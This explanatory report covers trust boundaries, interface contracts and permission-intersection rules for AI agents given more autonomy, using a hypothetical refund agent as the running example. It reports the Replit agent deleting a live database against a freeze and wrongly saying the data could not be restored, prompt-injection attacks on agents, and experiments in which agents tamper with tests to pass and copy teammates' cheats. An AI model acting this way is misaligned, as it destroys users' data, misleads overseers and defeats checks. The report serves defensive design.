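# Trust boundaries, named owners and review checkpoints for AI systems given more autonomy

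## What it means to widen an AI system's autonomy

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. A chatbot that explains a shop's returns policy gives advice, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent connected to the shop's payment system can read the complaint, look up the order, send the refund and check that it arrived. Many organizations are now moving from systems that advise to systems that act. This disrupts arrangements that nobody had needed to write down, because an employee used to judge the advice before acting on it.

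Five practices are meant to make those arrangements explicit. An organization draws trust boundaries, the lines at which data, instructions or requests pass between parties that it trusts to different degrees. It writes a contract for each interface between systems, names an owner for each boundary, records the assumptions the deployment's safety depends on, and reviews the case again before giving the system more freedom. Noticing when a system gains freedom is harder than it sounds, but all five practices depend on it.

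*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The language model does the planning. The harness is software that runs in a loop, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the outcomes back to the model. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, files, websites and memory. The loop lets an agent try another approach when one fails, which a model given a single prompt cannot do. A model on its own only produces text, and the surrounding software turns that text into a payment or a deleted file, so an organization can build limits into that software that do not depend on the model's good judgement.

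### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what a system is technically able to do, such as write a working payroll program. Autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person directing or approving each step. A coding agent that works for forty minutes before asking a person for input has a good deal of autonomy. Authority is the set of permissions a system has, which determines what it may read, change, send, spend or commit to. An agent with the login to the company's bank account has authority, even if it isn't capable of handling the company's banking well.

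An AI system's autonomy, capability and authority can vary separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs all day in the background unsupervised but can only use a calculator. It has high autonomy and can do almost no damage. Another agent may have a wide range of tools but ask before using any of them. *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* (Larsen, 2025) contrasts a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and low authority, with a personal digital assistant, which reads private data on several platforms and acts in its user's name. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written largely by ExxonMobil staff, observes that human workplaces make a similar distinction, since an employee may be able to do a job and still need a signature first.

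Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the model's capability. Some usage data support this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. This increase was smooth, whereas it should have jumped with each new model if capability alone set autonomy. Anthropic infers that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the data cover one product, used mostly for programming, and the longest stretches shortened a little after mid-January.

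### How autonomy widens

People use "giving the system more autonomy" to mean a change in any of the three properties, and an organization that watches only one will miss changes in the others.

New tools and actions are the most visible change, though even these can arrive without notice. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which an outside server publishes each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The user approves a tool before the agent calls it. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examines later updates that still accept every old call but also accept new ones. For example, a tool that ran commands in one fixed interpreter (the program that executes them) might now let the agent choose the interpreter. A rule about permitted commands, written for the old interpreter, would then no longer determine what may run. The paper surveyed eight products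 and could not determine whether two of them check if an update widens the agent's authority. It found no such check in the other six, though one has an optional check that flags any change. Agents can also extend their own abilities. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a coding agent that installs a software package can then do whatever the package can do.

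Widening an AI system's autonomy can also mean raising its limits, for example from $50 to $500 per payment, or from twenty to two thousand payments a day. Raising the number of payments attracts less attention because each payment looks as harmless as before.

Approvals often disappear without any decision by the organization. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user turns that off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they were still paying attention but had switched from approving actions beforehand to stepping in afterwards. That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding assistant whose work is easy to undo. It would be riskier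 for payments, which are harder to undo, but because habits shift gradually, nobody has to consider that difference before the approvals stop.

Longer unattended runs have a similar effect, because more steps pass between human checks and a small early mistake has more time to compound. New data and new counterparties change the agent's situation even when its permissions stay the same. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent that deals only with other agents of the same organization, one on a platform where several organizations have agreed on rules, and one on the open internet, where no common authority exists. The deploying organization has full control only in the first setting. An agent that moves beyond it can receive text from strangers, some of whom will want something from the agent.

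The last way to widen a system's autonomy is to put a stronger model under unchanged permissions. In February 2026 the automation company UiPath announced in its *Notas de la versión de Agents* (2026) that Anthropic was retiring Claude Sonnet 3.5 and that deployed agents built on it would move automatically to Sonnet 4.5. The move was a way to avoid disruption, as the notice said, but it also meant that a customer's agent could switch to a different model, with the same passwords, without the customer deciding on the change.

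This kind of widening is easy to miss because it does not trigger change control, the procedure by which an organization's staff log and approve modifications to their own systems. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that a provider's new release is not a change event inside the institution that uses it. A reviewer who compares the permissions before and after the release finds them identical, even though some were safe only because the old model could not do much with them. Access to a general command line, for example, is riskier when the model can write and run a program that reaches every system on the network than when it can only list files. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) adds that many agents in one company may share a model, in which case a flaw in the model affects all of them at once.

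A newer model may also be worse at something the deployment relied on. Guangshuo Zang, an engineer at the testing company Promptfoo, reports that a customer's agent became less resistant to prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads, after an upgrade from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. Its resistance fell from 94% to 71% because the new model followed embedded instructions more literally. This is one vendor's test of one agent, on models long since superseded, and it doesn't show how often upgrades have this effect. It does show that test results for one model may not hold for its replacement. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to a trading agent, whose authority shrinks when someone swaps the model behind it and no other evidence covers the gap. An agent can also change without a vendor's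 involvement. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, consider agents that keep memories, pick up skills and revise their own workflows, until the agent using a permission is no longer the one its user evaluated.

### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading autonomy well before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, is the usual starting point. Robots that could work alone on the seabed were out of reach at the time, and full manual control was tedious and prone to error, so the report set out the options in between. The condensed version of its list has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives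 the human a limited time to object before it goes ahead. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The step from 5 to 6 deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an action that a distracted supervisor would have stopped by doing nothing now goes ahead.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, checked the original three-page table and found that its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later writers applied the levels to whole machines. Johnson and colleagues object that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. The objection also applies to agents, which make many decisions in one run. An agent can be at level 7 for looking up an order and at level 5 for paying money out, and a single level for the whole agent would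 hide this important difference.

Feng and colleagues' scale grades an AI system's autonomy by the role left to the user. They vary only that role and keep the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarizes on demand and completes code while the user does the research | Makes the plan and approves any action the agent proposes |
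| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks in parallel | Edits the plan and the results, and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to pursue | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Picks its own sources and data, and asks only for passwords or a yes to the report's format | Names beforehand the actions that need approval, then accepts or refuses |
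| 5. Observer | Writes the whole report and works around obstacles | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch |

The level names in Feng and colleagues' scale describe the human's role, which can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, also lists an older scale in which "consultant" is the AI's role and sits at level 2. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, nevertheless uses Feng and colleagues' scale unchanged. The scale's weak spot is the fourth row, because an approver who always clicks yes is in effect an observer. Feng and colleagues themselves ask how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping.

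### Reversibility, and why advice differs from action

Neither scale measures how bad a mistake would be. Zheng and colleagues criticize the five roles for this, and their own procedure for deciding how much autonomy to allow includes a question about reversibility, meaning whether someone can restore the earlier state before an action does lasting harm. They contrast a coding agent that commits a change to a source-control repository, which keeps the previous version, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process, which can't be reversed.

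Whether an action can be reversed depends on its setting. Anthropic gives an example, adapted from its internal incident log, in its description of a feature that automatically screens Claude Code's actions. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The request could refer to either routine tidying or an irreversible deletion, and the user had not specified which because a colleague would probably have known or asked.

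In its February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate is based on Claude's own classification of about a million individual actions, nearly half of them in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. It doesn't measure how much harm actions cause or what their combined effect is. For example, many small refunds can add up to a substantial loss, as an article on the technology site ITWeb points out.

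The same article describes an agent that pays a refund within seconds and closes the case. Finance later discovers that the purchase fell outside the refund window and that the customer never returned the item. If the agent had only recommended the refund, an employee could have caught the error before any money moved. Bad advice can still mislead the person who relies on it, but when an agent acts on its own, the account has already changed by the time anyone reviews the decision. The company can then only try to recover the money, which may depend on the customer's willingness to send it back.

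### The refund agent

At a hypothetical online retailer, a customer-service agent reads complaints, looks up orders and drafts refunds. An employee checks each draft, corrects any mistakes and pays the refund. The drafts have been good for months, the queue is long, and management wants to let the agent pay refunds itself. On Sheridan and Verplank's list, the decision to pay would move from level 4 to level 7. The agent would also gain the authority to move money, though its capability would stay the same.

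The employee at the button did more than press it. Duet (2026), in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, argues that agents lack the constraints people apply without thinking, and cites Mona, an AI agent that the startup Andon Labs put in charge of a Stockholm café. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had itself designed. Poor planning may explain that as well as missing rules do, but no café owner would think to write the rule down for a human manager. The retailer's staff carry plenty of knowledge of this sort, and each of the five practices turns a piece of it into a question that someone has to answer:

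- Staff treat a customer's message as a claim to check. If it says "your manager already approved this", nobody pays on the strength of it. For the trust boundary, the question is which incoming text may direct the agent, and what software outside the model must check before money leaves.
- When the payment screen freezes, staff look to see whether the refund went through before they press the button again. The interface contract has to settle what the agent does when the payment system gives no answer.
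- Staff take odd cases to the shift supervisor, who can tell everyone to hold refunds for the afternoon. Once the agent pays, who answers for its payments, and who can stop them? Naming an owner settles that.
- Staff know that the warehouse logs returned goods in the evening, so a missing return at noon means little. An assumption register asks which facts like this one the agent's safety depends on, and how anyone would notice if the warehouse changed its routine.
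- Staff know which kinds of draft they keep having to correct, though nobody has counted. The stage review needs the count: how many corrections, in which kinds of case, are few enough to let the agent pay, and up to what amount?

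## Drawing and enforcing trust boundaries

When a customer writes "your manager already approved this" to a retailer's AI refund agent, the agent receives the claim as text alongside the retailer's own instructions, which are also text. Before the agent pays anyone, the retailer has to find every place where words or requests from a less trusted party can reach it, and decide what to check at each one. Software engineers do this through threat modelling, in which a team diagrams a system and works out how someone could abuse it.

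### Data-flow diagrams

*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) traces the company's threat modeling method to an internal paper that Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder wrote in 1999. Engineers start with a data-flow diagram made of four elements: external entities (people, websites and other systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores (files and databases) and data flows (the arrows between them). Microsoft added a dotted line, called a trust boundary, between parts that operate at different privilege levels. The team then examines each element for typical threats, such as a false identity or tampered data. It chooses a remedy for each threat and checks that the diagram still matches the code.

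Microsoft's current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, says that a request crossing a trust boundary often needs authentication (proof of who is asking) and authorization (a decision on whether to allow it), and that data crossing the boundary may need to be validated or blocked. An older tutorial on Microsoft's developer site defines the boundary more broadly, as existing wherever one component does not trust another, even if both have the same privileges. This definition suits agents better because a company may give several agents identical permissions and still have reason to check what they pass to each other.

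Shostack claims only that the method is useful. Microsoft made individuals sign off that each threat model's trust boundaries were complete, but it had no automatic way to compare a diagram with the finished code, and Shostack listed that as an open research problem. Agents make this comparison harder, because an agent that installs a new tool mid-task can put the diagram out of date.

### Mapping the refund agent

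For an agent, the method comes down to five steps:

1. List the parties. The retailer would name the customer, its own staff, the payment provider and the warehouse. It should also include anyone who merely writes something the agent will read, such as a courier that publishes tracking pages.
2. Draw the flows between them, including the notes that the agent saves for its own later use.
3. Mark each change of trust. A complaint in the retailer's own database is still the customer's text, so the line belongs around the complaint and not only around the building. Shostack observes that data is trustworthy only for particular purposes. The complaint may be good evidence of what the customer wants and no evidence at all of what a manager approved.
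4. State what the system checks at each line.
5. Name the enforcement point, the component outside the model that allows or refuses the crossing.

The fifth step is the easiest to leave vague. The World Economic Forum's playbook for authorizing agents has a useful test for it, which a design passes only when every limit on the agent's authority has a defined technical enforcement point and no critical boundary relies solely on another AI's oversight. The Forum also wants controls placed where they are easy to audit and hard to bypass, such as in tool permissions or transaction limits.

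An agent has six main crossings. Reid and colleagues describe most of the controls below, which the table fits to the refund agent.

| Crossing | What could go wrong | What the retailer checks | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| User instructions | A customer claims a manager's approval, or someone else's order | The logged-in account owns the order | Order system |
| Retrieved text | An attachment contains instructions for the agent | The model that reads attachments has no tools to act with | Harness |
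| Tools | The agent requests a refund that is too large or goes to the wrong card | Amount, payee and number of refunds that day | Payment service |
| Stored memory | A false note affects later cases, or one customer's details reach another | Who wrote the note, from what source and about whom | Memory store |
| Other agents | An agent without payment rights asks one that has them | The caller's own permissions | Authorization service |
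| Open internet | A web page carries an attack, or the agent sends customer data out | The destination is on an approved list | Network gateway |

The interface contract defines exactly what may cross each trust boundary. Tools also need an inventory, and the World Economic Forum asks for one that lists every Model Context Protocol connection with its scope and the conditions for revoking it.

Retrieved text is the hardest of the six, because information and instructions look alike when both are ordinary language. Filters catch many attacks but not all, so Reid and colleagues describe designs that limit what a successful attack can do. In one, a quarantined agent with no permission to act reads the untrusted text and passes on a paraphrase. In another, the agent works with placeholders such as "this customer's card", and trusted software fills in the real number only after checking that the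 destination is allowed to receive it. An attacker can still mislead this second agent, but it can't leak the card number because it never has it.

Text can also change after someone has checked it. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, which found 506 attempts to plant instructions in posts within 72 hours. A separate disclosure found that anyone could edit existing posts there without logging in. A company that had vetted a post could not assume that its agent would later read the same words, so text has to be checked each time it crosses the trust boundary.

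### Why a rule in a prompt is not an enforcement point

Companies often write an agent's limits into its prompt, such as never refunding more than $50 or never touching the live database. The model processes these instructions together with the customer's complaint, the tool results and everything else in its input. The instructions make a forbidden action less likely, but if the model produces the command anyway, the software running the agent executes it if the agent's login allows it. A payment service with a $50 cap refuses a $60 refund regardless of what the model has read.

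Prompt rules also tend to fail in the situations they are meant for. Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) in which models summarizing meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Those models are now old and newer ones follow instructions better, but even a low failure rate matters when an agent acts thousands of times a day and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, argues that controls must be kept outside anything the model can write to. It bases this partly on the July 2026 evaluation in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face.

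Prompt rules are still worth writing because no payment service can check whether a customer's story is plausible. The retailer has to leave that to the model and its instructions, but it can cap the loss when the model gets it wrong.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app by describing it to the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a freeze on all changes, and by SaaStr's count he had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

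None of those warnings changed what the agent could access. Replit used a single database for both development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it while building the app. Lemkin's team had assumed that development and live data were kept separate. A data-flow diagram would have shown that the agent was connected to the only copy of the data in use, with no control in between that could block a deletion. Replit's architecture also offered no way to enforce the freeze.

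The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by hand. An agent's statements about its own failures are also data crossing a trust boundary, and believing this one could have made the loss permanent.

In a July 20 post that NDTV reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun automatically separating development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Replit also improved its restore function and promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr concluded that the separation would have prevented the loss, which seems right because the same commands would have destroyed only test data.

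The boundary is now much firmer. According to Replit's documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps it can read live data, but only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure, such as deleting a column, reach the production database only when the user publishes the app. If a change could remove data, Replit first flags it, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user's approval.

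A user who approves changes without reading them can still lose data. For example, if the user fails to confirm that a column has been renamed, the system drops the old column and its contents. Replit describes these protections for the databases it manages, but an app can also connect to an outside database with a password the user supplies, so the diagram needs a boundary line there too. Copying an app used to open another unnoticed route, because on Replit's older infrastructure the copy inherited the original's database connection and both apps could write to the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion. SaaStr also doubted that the new planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

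### Delegation and the intersection rule

Lemkin's agent misused its own access, but when agents can call on each other, one may cause damage through another's access. Suppose the retailer splits the work between a complaints agent, which talks to customers, and a payments agent, which is allowed to move money. A customer persuades the complaints agent to request a refund that nobody authorized. The payments agent treats the request as legitimate and pays the refund.

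Security engineers use the term "confused deputy problem" for cases where a party with authority uses it on behalf of a party without it. Reid and colleagues note that the problem predates AI but that language models are especially prone to it, because their training doesn't generally teach them to question whether the sender of an instruction had the right to give it. In a variant, an agent that lacks the permissions for a task creates a new agent that has them and delegates the task to it.

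The World Economic Forum's answer is that an agent called by another works under the intersection of the two agents' permissions. Write P(A) for the set of actions the caller may take and P(B) for the set the called agent may take. Then:

P(B when called by A) = P(A) ∩ P(B)

For example:

- The complaints agent may {read orders, email customers}.
- The payments agent may {read orders, pay refunds, change bank details}.
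- The payments agent, when the complaints agent calls it, may only {read orders}.

The customer's trick now fails. The complaints agent can still pass on the request, and the payments agent may still accept it, but the authorization service refuses it because paying refunds is not in the intersection of their permissions. In a longer chain, the system intersects the permissions of every agent, so adding an agent can shrink the set but never enlarge it. The variant with a newly created agent also fails, because an agent cannot pass on authority it lacks.

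Strictly applied, the rule also blocks the legitimate refunds the retailer wanted. To allow them, the retailer can give the complaints agent its own narrow permission, such as requesting refunds of up to $50 on the order under discussion, without giving it the login to the payment system. If the payments agent may pay up to $500, the intersection of the two permissions is refunds of up to $50 on that order. An employee authorized to approve larger refunds could still call the same payments agent for a $300 refund.

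For the rule to work, the authorization service needs a verified identity for each caller, since a message saying it comes from the finance department doesn't prove that it does. If several agents share one account, the service can't determine which set of permissions to intersect. Reid and colleagues add that the service should check permissions at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a handoff, because someone may have withdrawn the caller's permission since the task began.

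The intersection rule does not help when someone deceives a caller that holds the permission. A fraudster who falsely claims that a kettle is broken can still get $45. The rule also does not limit what agents do together. The World Economic Forum warns that components which each obey their limits can jointly breach a company's policy, for instance by issuing many small refunds to the same person. The playbook draws on workshops and interviews, so the rule is a design principle rather than a trial result, though its logic is sound for the one failure it addresses.

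### How far an organization's reach extends

To apply the rule, someone must be able to look up both agents' permissions and refuse the call. The retailer can do that for its own agents but not for a supplier's, so how far it can apply the rule depends on which of Reid and colleagues' three governance tiers it operates in. They define each tier by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The World Economic Forum uses nearly the same three levels.

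Under singular governance, all the agents belong to one organization. It trusts them because it knows where they came from, and it can set permissions, read logs and order shutdowns for all of them. The retailer's complaints and payments agents are in this category, even if an outside vendor supplies the model.

Under federated governance, organizations share a platform with agreed rules. If a retailer's purchasing agent negotiated with suppliers' agents on a trading platform, the retailer would govern only its own side. It could not inspect a supplier's agent or install an enforcement point inside the supplier's systems. It would rely on the agreement to allocate liability and provide for disputes, and on the platform's infrastructure to verify identities and reject malformed messages. Once its agent had committed to an order, the retailer could not reverse it alone, and a dispute would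 be resolved only as fast as people or courts could act. Reid and colleagues count a division or even a team as an organization if it governs its own agents, so a large company may have such boundaries between its own units.

In open environments such as the public internet, Reid and colleagues recommend that an organization default to distrust, and contain and verify every interaction. The retailer can control what its own agent reads, reveals and agrees to, but it cannot discipline a stranger's agent, which may return under a new name.

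Reid and colleagues write that an organization enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there, but they also describe how a company can enter one without choosing to. It builds a service for human customers, and some of them start sending agents in their place, perhaps through a browser with AI built in. A retailer, for example, may believe it runs a closed system when its complaints agent is already negotiating with software that nobody at the retailer governs. The tier is federated if the customer has logged in and can be relied on to keep to the terms of use, and open otherwise. Since the retailer often can't tell whether a person or an agent is typing, it would do best to design the customer boundary as if an agent were on the other side.

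### Whether agents inside one boundary can trust each other

Controlling every agent does not make their output reliable. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, which the agents then treated as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list for four days while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. This happened without an outside attack or any agent exceeding its permissions.

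Agreement among agents is not strong confirmation either. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The most detailed evidence concerns cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Vaid told agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish, and not to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it did either to pass the faulty test. In the team conditions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not.

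The main results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, in several separate experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

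The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A check can block bad work and still leave it where other agents will copy it.

Vaid considers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the record may simply supply a method that works. The label experiments favour permission, since the same code spread much more when the record labelled it "accepted". Of 68 lone agents given a single sentence saying that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. But most agents also copied a cheat with an automatic "rejected" label, which suggests that the method matters too and that correcting the label would only partly solve the problem.

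Cheating also spread beyond a single team. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent saw the latest work of six neighbours, and the record carried no labels this time. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Cheating occurred in 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds. On the networks' second problem, no agents cheated.

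The timing of a warning made a large difference. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning when the record had accepted it.

These percentages may not apply to other work, because every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass, which puts unusual pressure on the rule, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Choosing a resistant model may help, but it is not reliable protection. In another study that Vaid cites, an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger, since it appeared in all the OpenAI models tested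 and in two open ones, even though all of these agents had a clear prohibition in their instructions.

A company that runs several agents should therefore treat the agents' shared record as a data store with its own trust boundary. Vaid recommends labelling work "accepted" only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and letting warnings reach the team before that label appears. Removing rejected work from the record might also help, though Vaid did not test this. Starting each task with a fresh agent looks promising. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

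## Writing the contract for each interface

A line on a diagram shows where a refund request must be checked, but the programmer who builds the check also needs to know what to accept, what to refuse and what to do when the payment service doesn't respond. An interface contract specifies this for both sides of the interface. Software engineers have long written such contracts for individual pieces of code, and much of their method also works for agents.

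### Design by contract

Bertrand Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compares a call from one piece of software to another with hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kg, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other, since the customer gets a fast delivery and the courier never has to carry a package that exceeds the limits.

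Meyer built three kinds of clause into the programming language Eiffel:

- A precondition is what the caller must guarantee before the call. If it is false, the bug is in the caller, and the called code owes nothing.
- A postcondition is what the called code must deliver in return. If the caller met the precondition and the postcondition is still false, the bug is in the called code.
- An invariant is a property that must hold before and after every operation, though it may lapse in the middle of one. An operation that starts with the invariant true and leaves it false is at fault.

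For a refund, the precondition might be that the customer owns the order and has paid for it. The postcondition is that the money goes back to the original card and the order record shows it. The invariant is that refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. With P, Q and I for the three, the payment service keeps its contract if:

(P and I before the call) ⇒ (Q and I after it)

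Meyer wanted only one side to be responsible for each condition. Many textbooks recommended "defensive programming", in which both sides check everything, but Meyer objected that redundant checks add complexity and therefore bugs. Eiffel could check the conditions while a program ran, but this was mainly for debugging, and developers could switch the checks off. Optional checks are suitable when the only risk is accidental error. An agent that reads strangers' messages may be acting on an attacker's instructions, so the payment service has to check the precondition on every call, even though the agent is still responsible for meeting it.

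Meyer's rule allows a replacement component to demand less of its callers or deliver more, but never the reverse, so that nobody who relied on the old contract is worse off. The tool updates that *SchemaCaps* examined satisfy this rule because they still accept every old request, yet they can increase an agent's authority. An agent's contract therefore also needs a list of forbidden actions and a version number that ties each approval to one specific text.

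### What an agent's contract adds

Meyer's clauses mostly concern a single call. An agent makes many calls, chooses their order and meets situations that nobody listed, so its contract has to set total limits as well as limits per action. The contract also has to state how long the agent may wait or keep trying, what it does when information is missing or contradictory, when it hands a case to a person, and what it logs.

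*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, counts a valid resolution, a justified abstention or an escalation as an acceptable result. An agent therefore keeps its contract when it passes an unusual case to an employee. Limits that change often can sit in a separate document with its own version, so the retailer could lower a payment cap in an afternoon without reopening the rest of the contract.

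Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, add budgets for money, computing and time. They repeat a story from another source about two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. A rule about individual messages would hardly have helped, but a limit on the total would have. When an agent delegates, Ye and Tan require the budgets b of its helpers to fit within its own budget B:

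b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

### The refund agent's contract

The retailer's contract between its refund agent and the payment service could look like this. The dollar amounts and times are illustrative.

| Clause | Terms | Software or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Both sides use version 1.0, and the service refuses requests under any other | Software |
| Precondition | The logged-in customer owns the order, has paid for it and is within the refund window | Software |
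| Grounds | The item is faulty, missing or returned | Judgement, except that software can look up a return |
| Permitted actions | Read the order, request a refund, ask for a payment's status, email the customer | Software |
| Forbidden actions | Pay to anything but the original payment method, or change bank details | Software |
| Limit per action | At most $50 per refund, and one refund per order | Software |
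| Total limit | At most 200 refunds a day, counting all copies of the agent | Software |
| Time limits | 30 seconds for an answer, 15 minutes to establish a payment's status | Software |
| Time-out | No second attempt until the first payment's status is known | Software |
| Missing or conflicting information | Do not pay, and escalate | Software for an empty field, judgement for a story that doesn't fit the photo |
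| Escalation | Send an employee the order, the proposed amount, the evidence and the reason for doubt | Judgement on when, software on what to include |
| Postcondition | The money goes to the original method, and the order record shows the amount and payment reference | Software |
| Invariant | Refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid | Software |
| Logging | Record each request, refusal and result, with the time and contract version | Software |

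The two limits together cap the agent's payments at 200 × $50 = $10,000 a day, but only if all copies of the agent share one count. If twenty copies each had their own limit of 200, the cap would be $200,000. Even with a shared count, two copies of the refund agent could both see that 199 refunds had gone out and both send the 200th. Meyer noted a similar problem when several processors share a queue: one can check that there is room and find the queue full by the time it acts. To prevent this, the payment service has to check the count and raise it in a single step.

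Without the limit of one refund per order, the agent could refund a $140 coffee machine in payments of $50, $50 and $40.

The time-out clause works as follows:

1. The agent requests a $45 refund for a kettle under a unique reference, and the payment service counts it towards the day's total.
2. After 30 seconds without an answer, the agent marks the refund "unknown". It must not mark it "failed".
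3. The agent asks for the status of that reference, which moves no money.
4. If the payment went through, the agent records it and closes the case. If it failed, the agent may try again. If the status is still unknown after 15 minutes, an employee takes over.

The ITWeb article warns that an automatic retry could pay the customer twice. Each $45 payment would be within the $50 limit, which therefore would not block the duplicate. The payment service can enforce the time-out clause itself by refusing any new request on an order with an unresolved payment.

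A refused request should never cause a limit to be loosened. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) criticizes contracts whose recovery step automatically relaxes a threshold after a violation, because an attacker could provoke violations to raise the threshold. A person can approve a wrongly blocked refund the next morning, but may not be able to recover money paid to a fraudster.

The judgement clauses are harder to enforce. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a design for agreements that software enforces on agents. When the parties sign, they can appoint an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, whose verdict both sides accept as the truth. The system records the verdict, so an agent can't ask again to get a better one. The retailer could appoint a model to examine photos of damaged goods. This would make the clause enforceable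 but not reliable, because a forged photo may deceive the expert too.

The contract still doesn't specify whether the amount is in dollars or cents. If the agent sends 45 to mean cents and the service reads it as dollars, a 45-cent refund becomes $45 and passes every limit in the table.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, to a mistake of this kind. It disappeared on September 23, 1999, as it was entering orbit around Mars. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver had built and operated it, and navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated its path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains what went wrong between the two teams.

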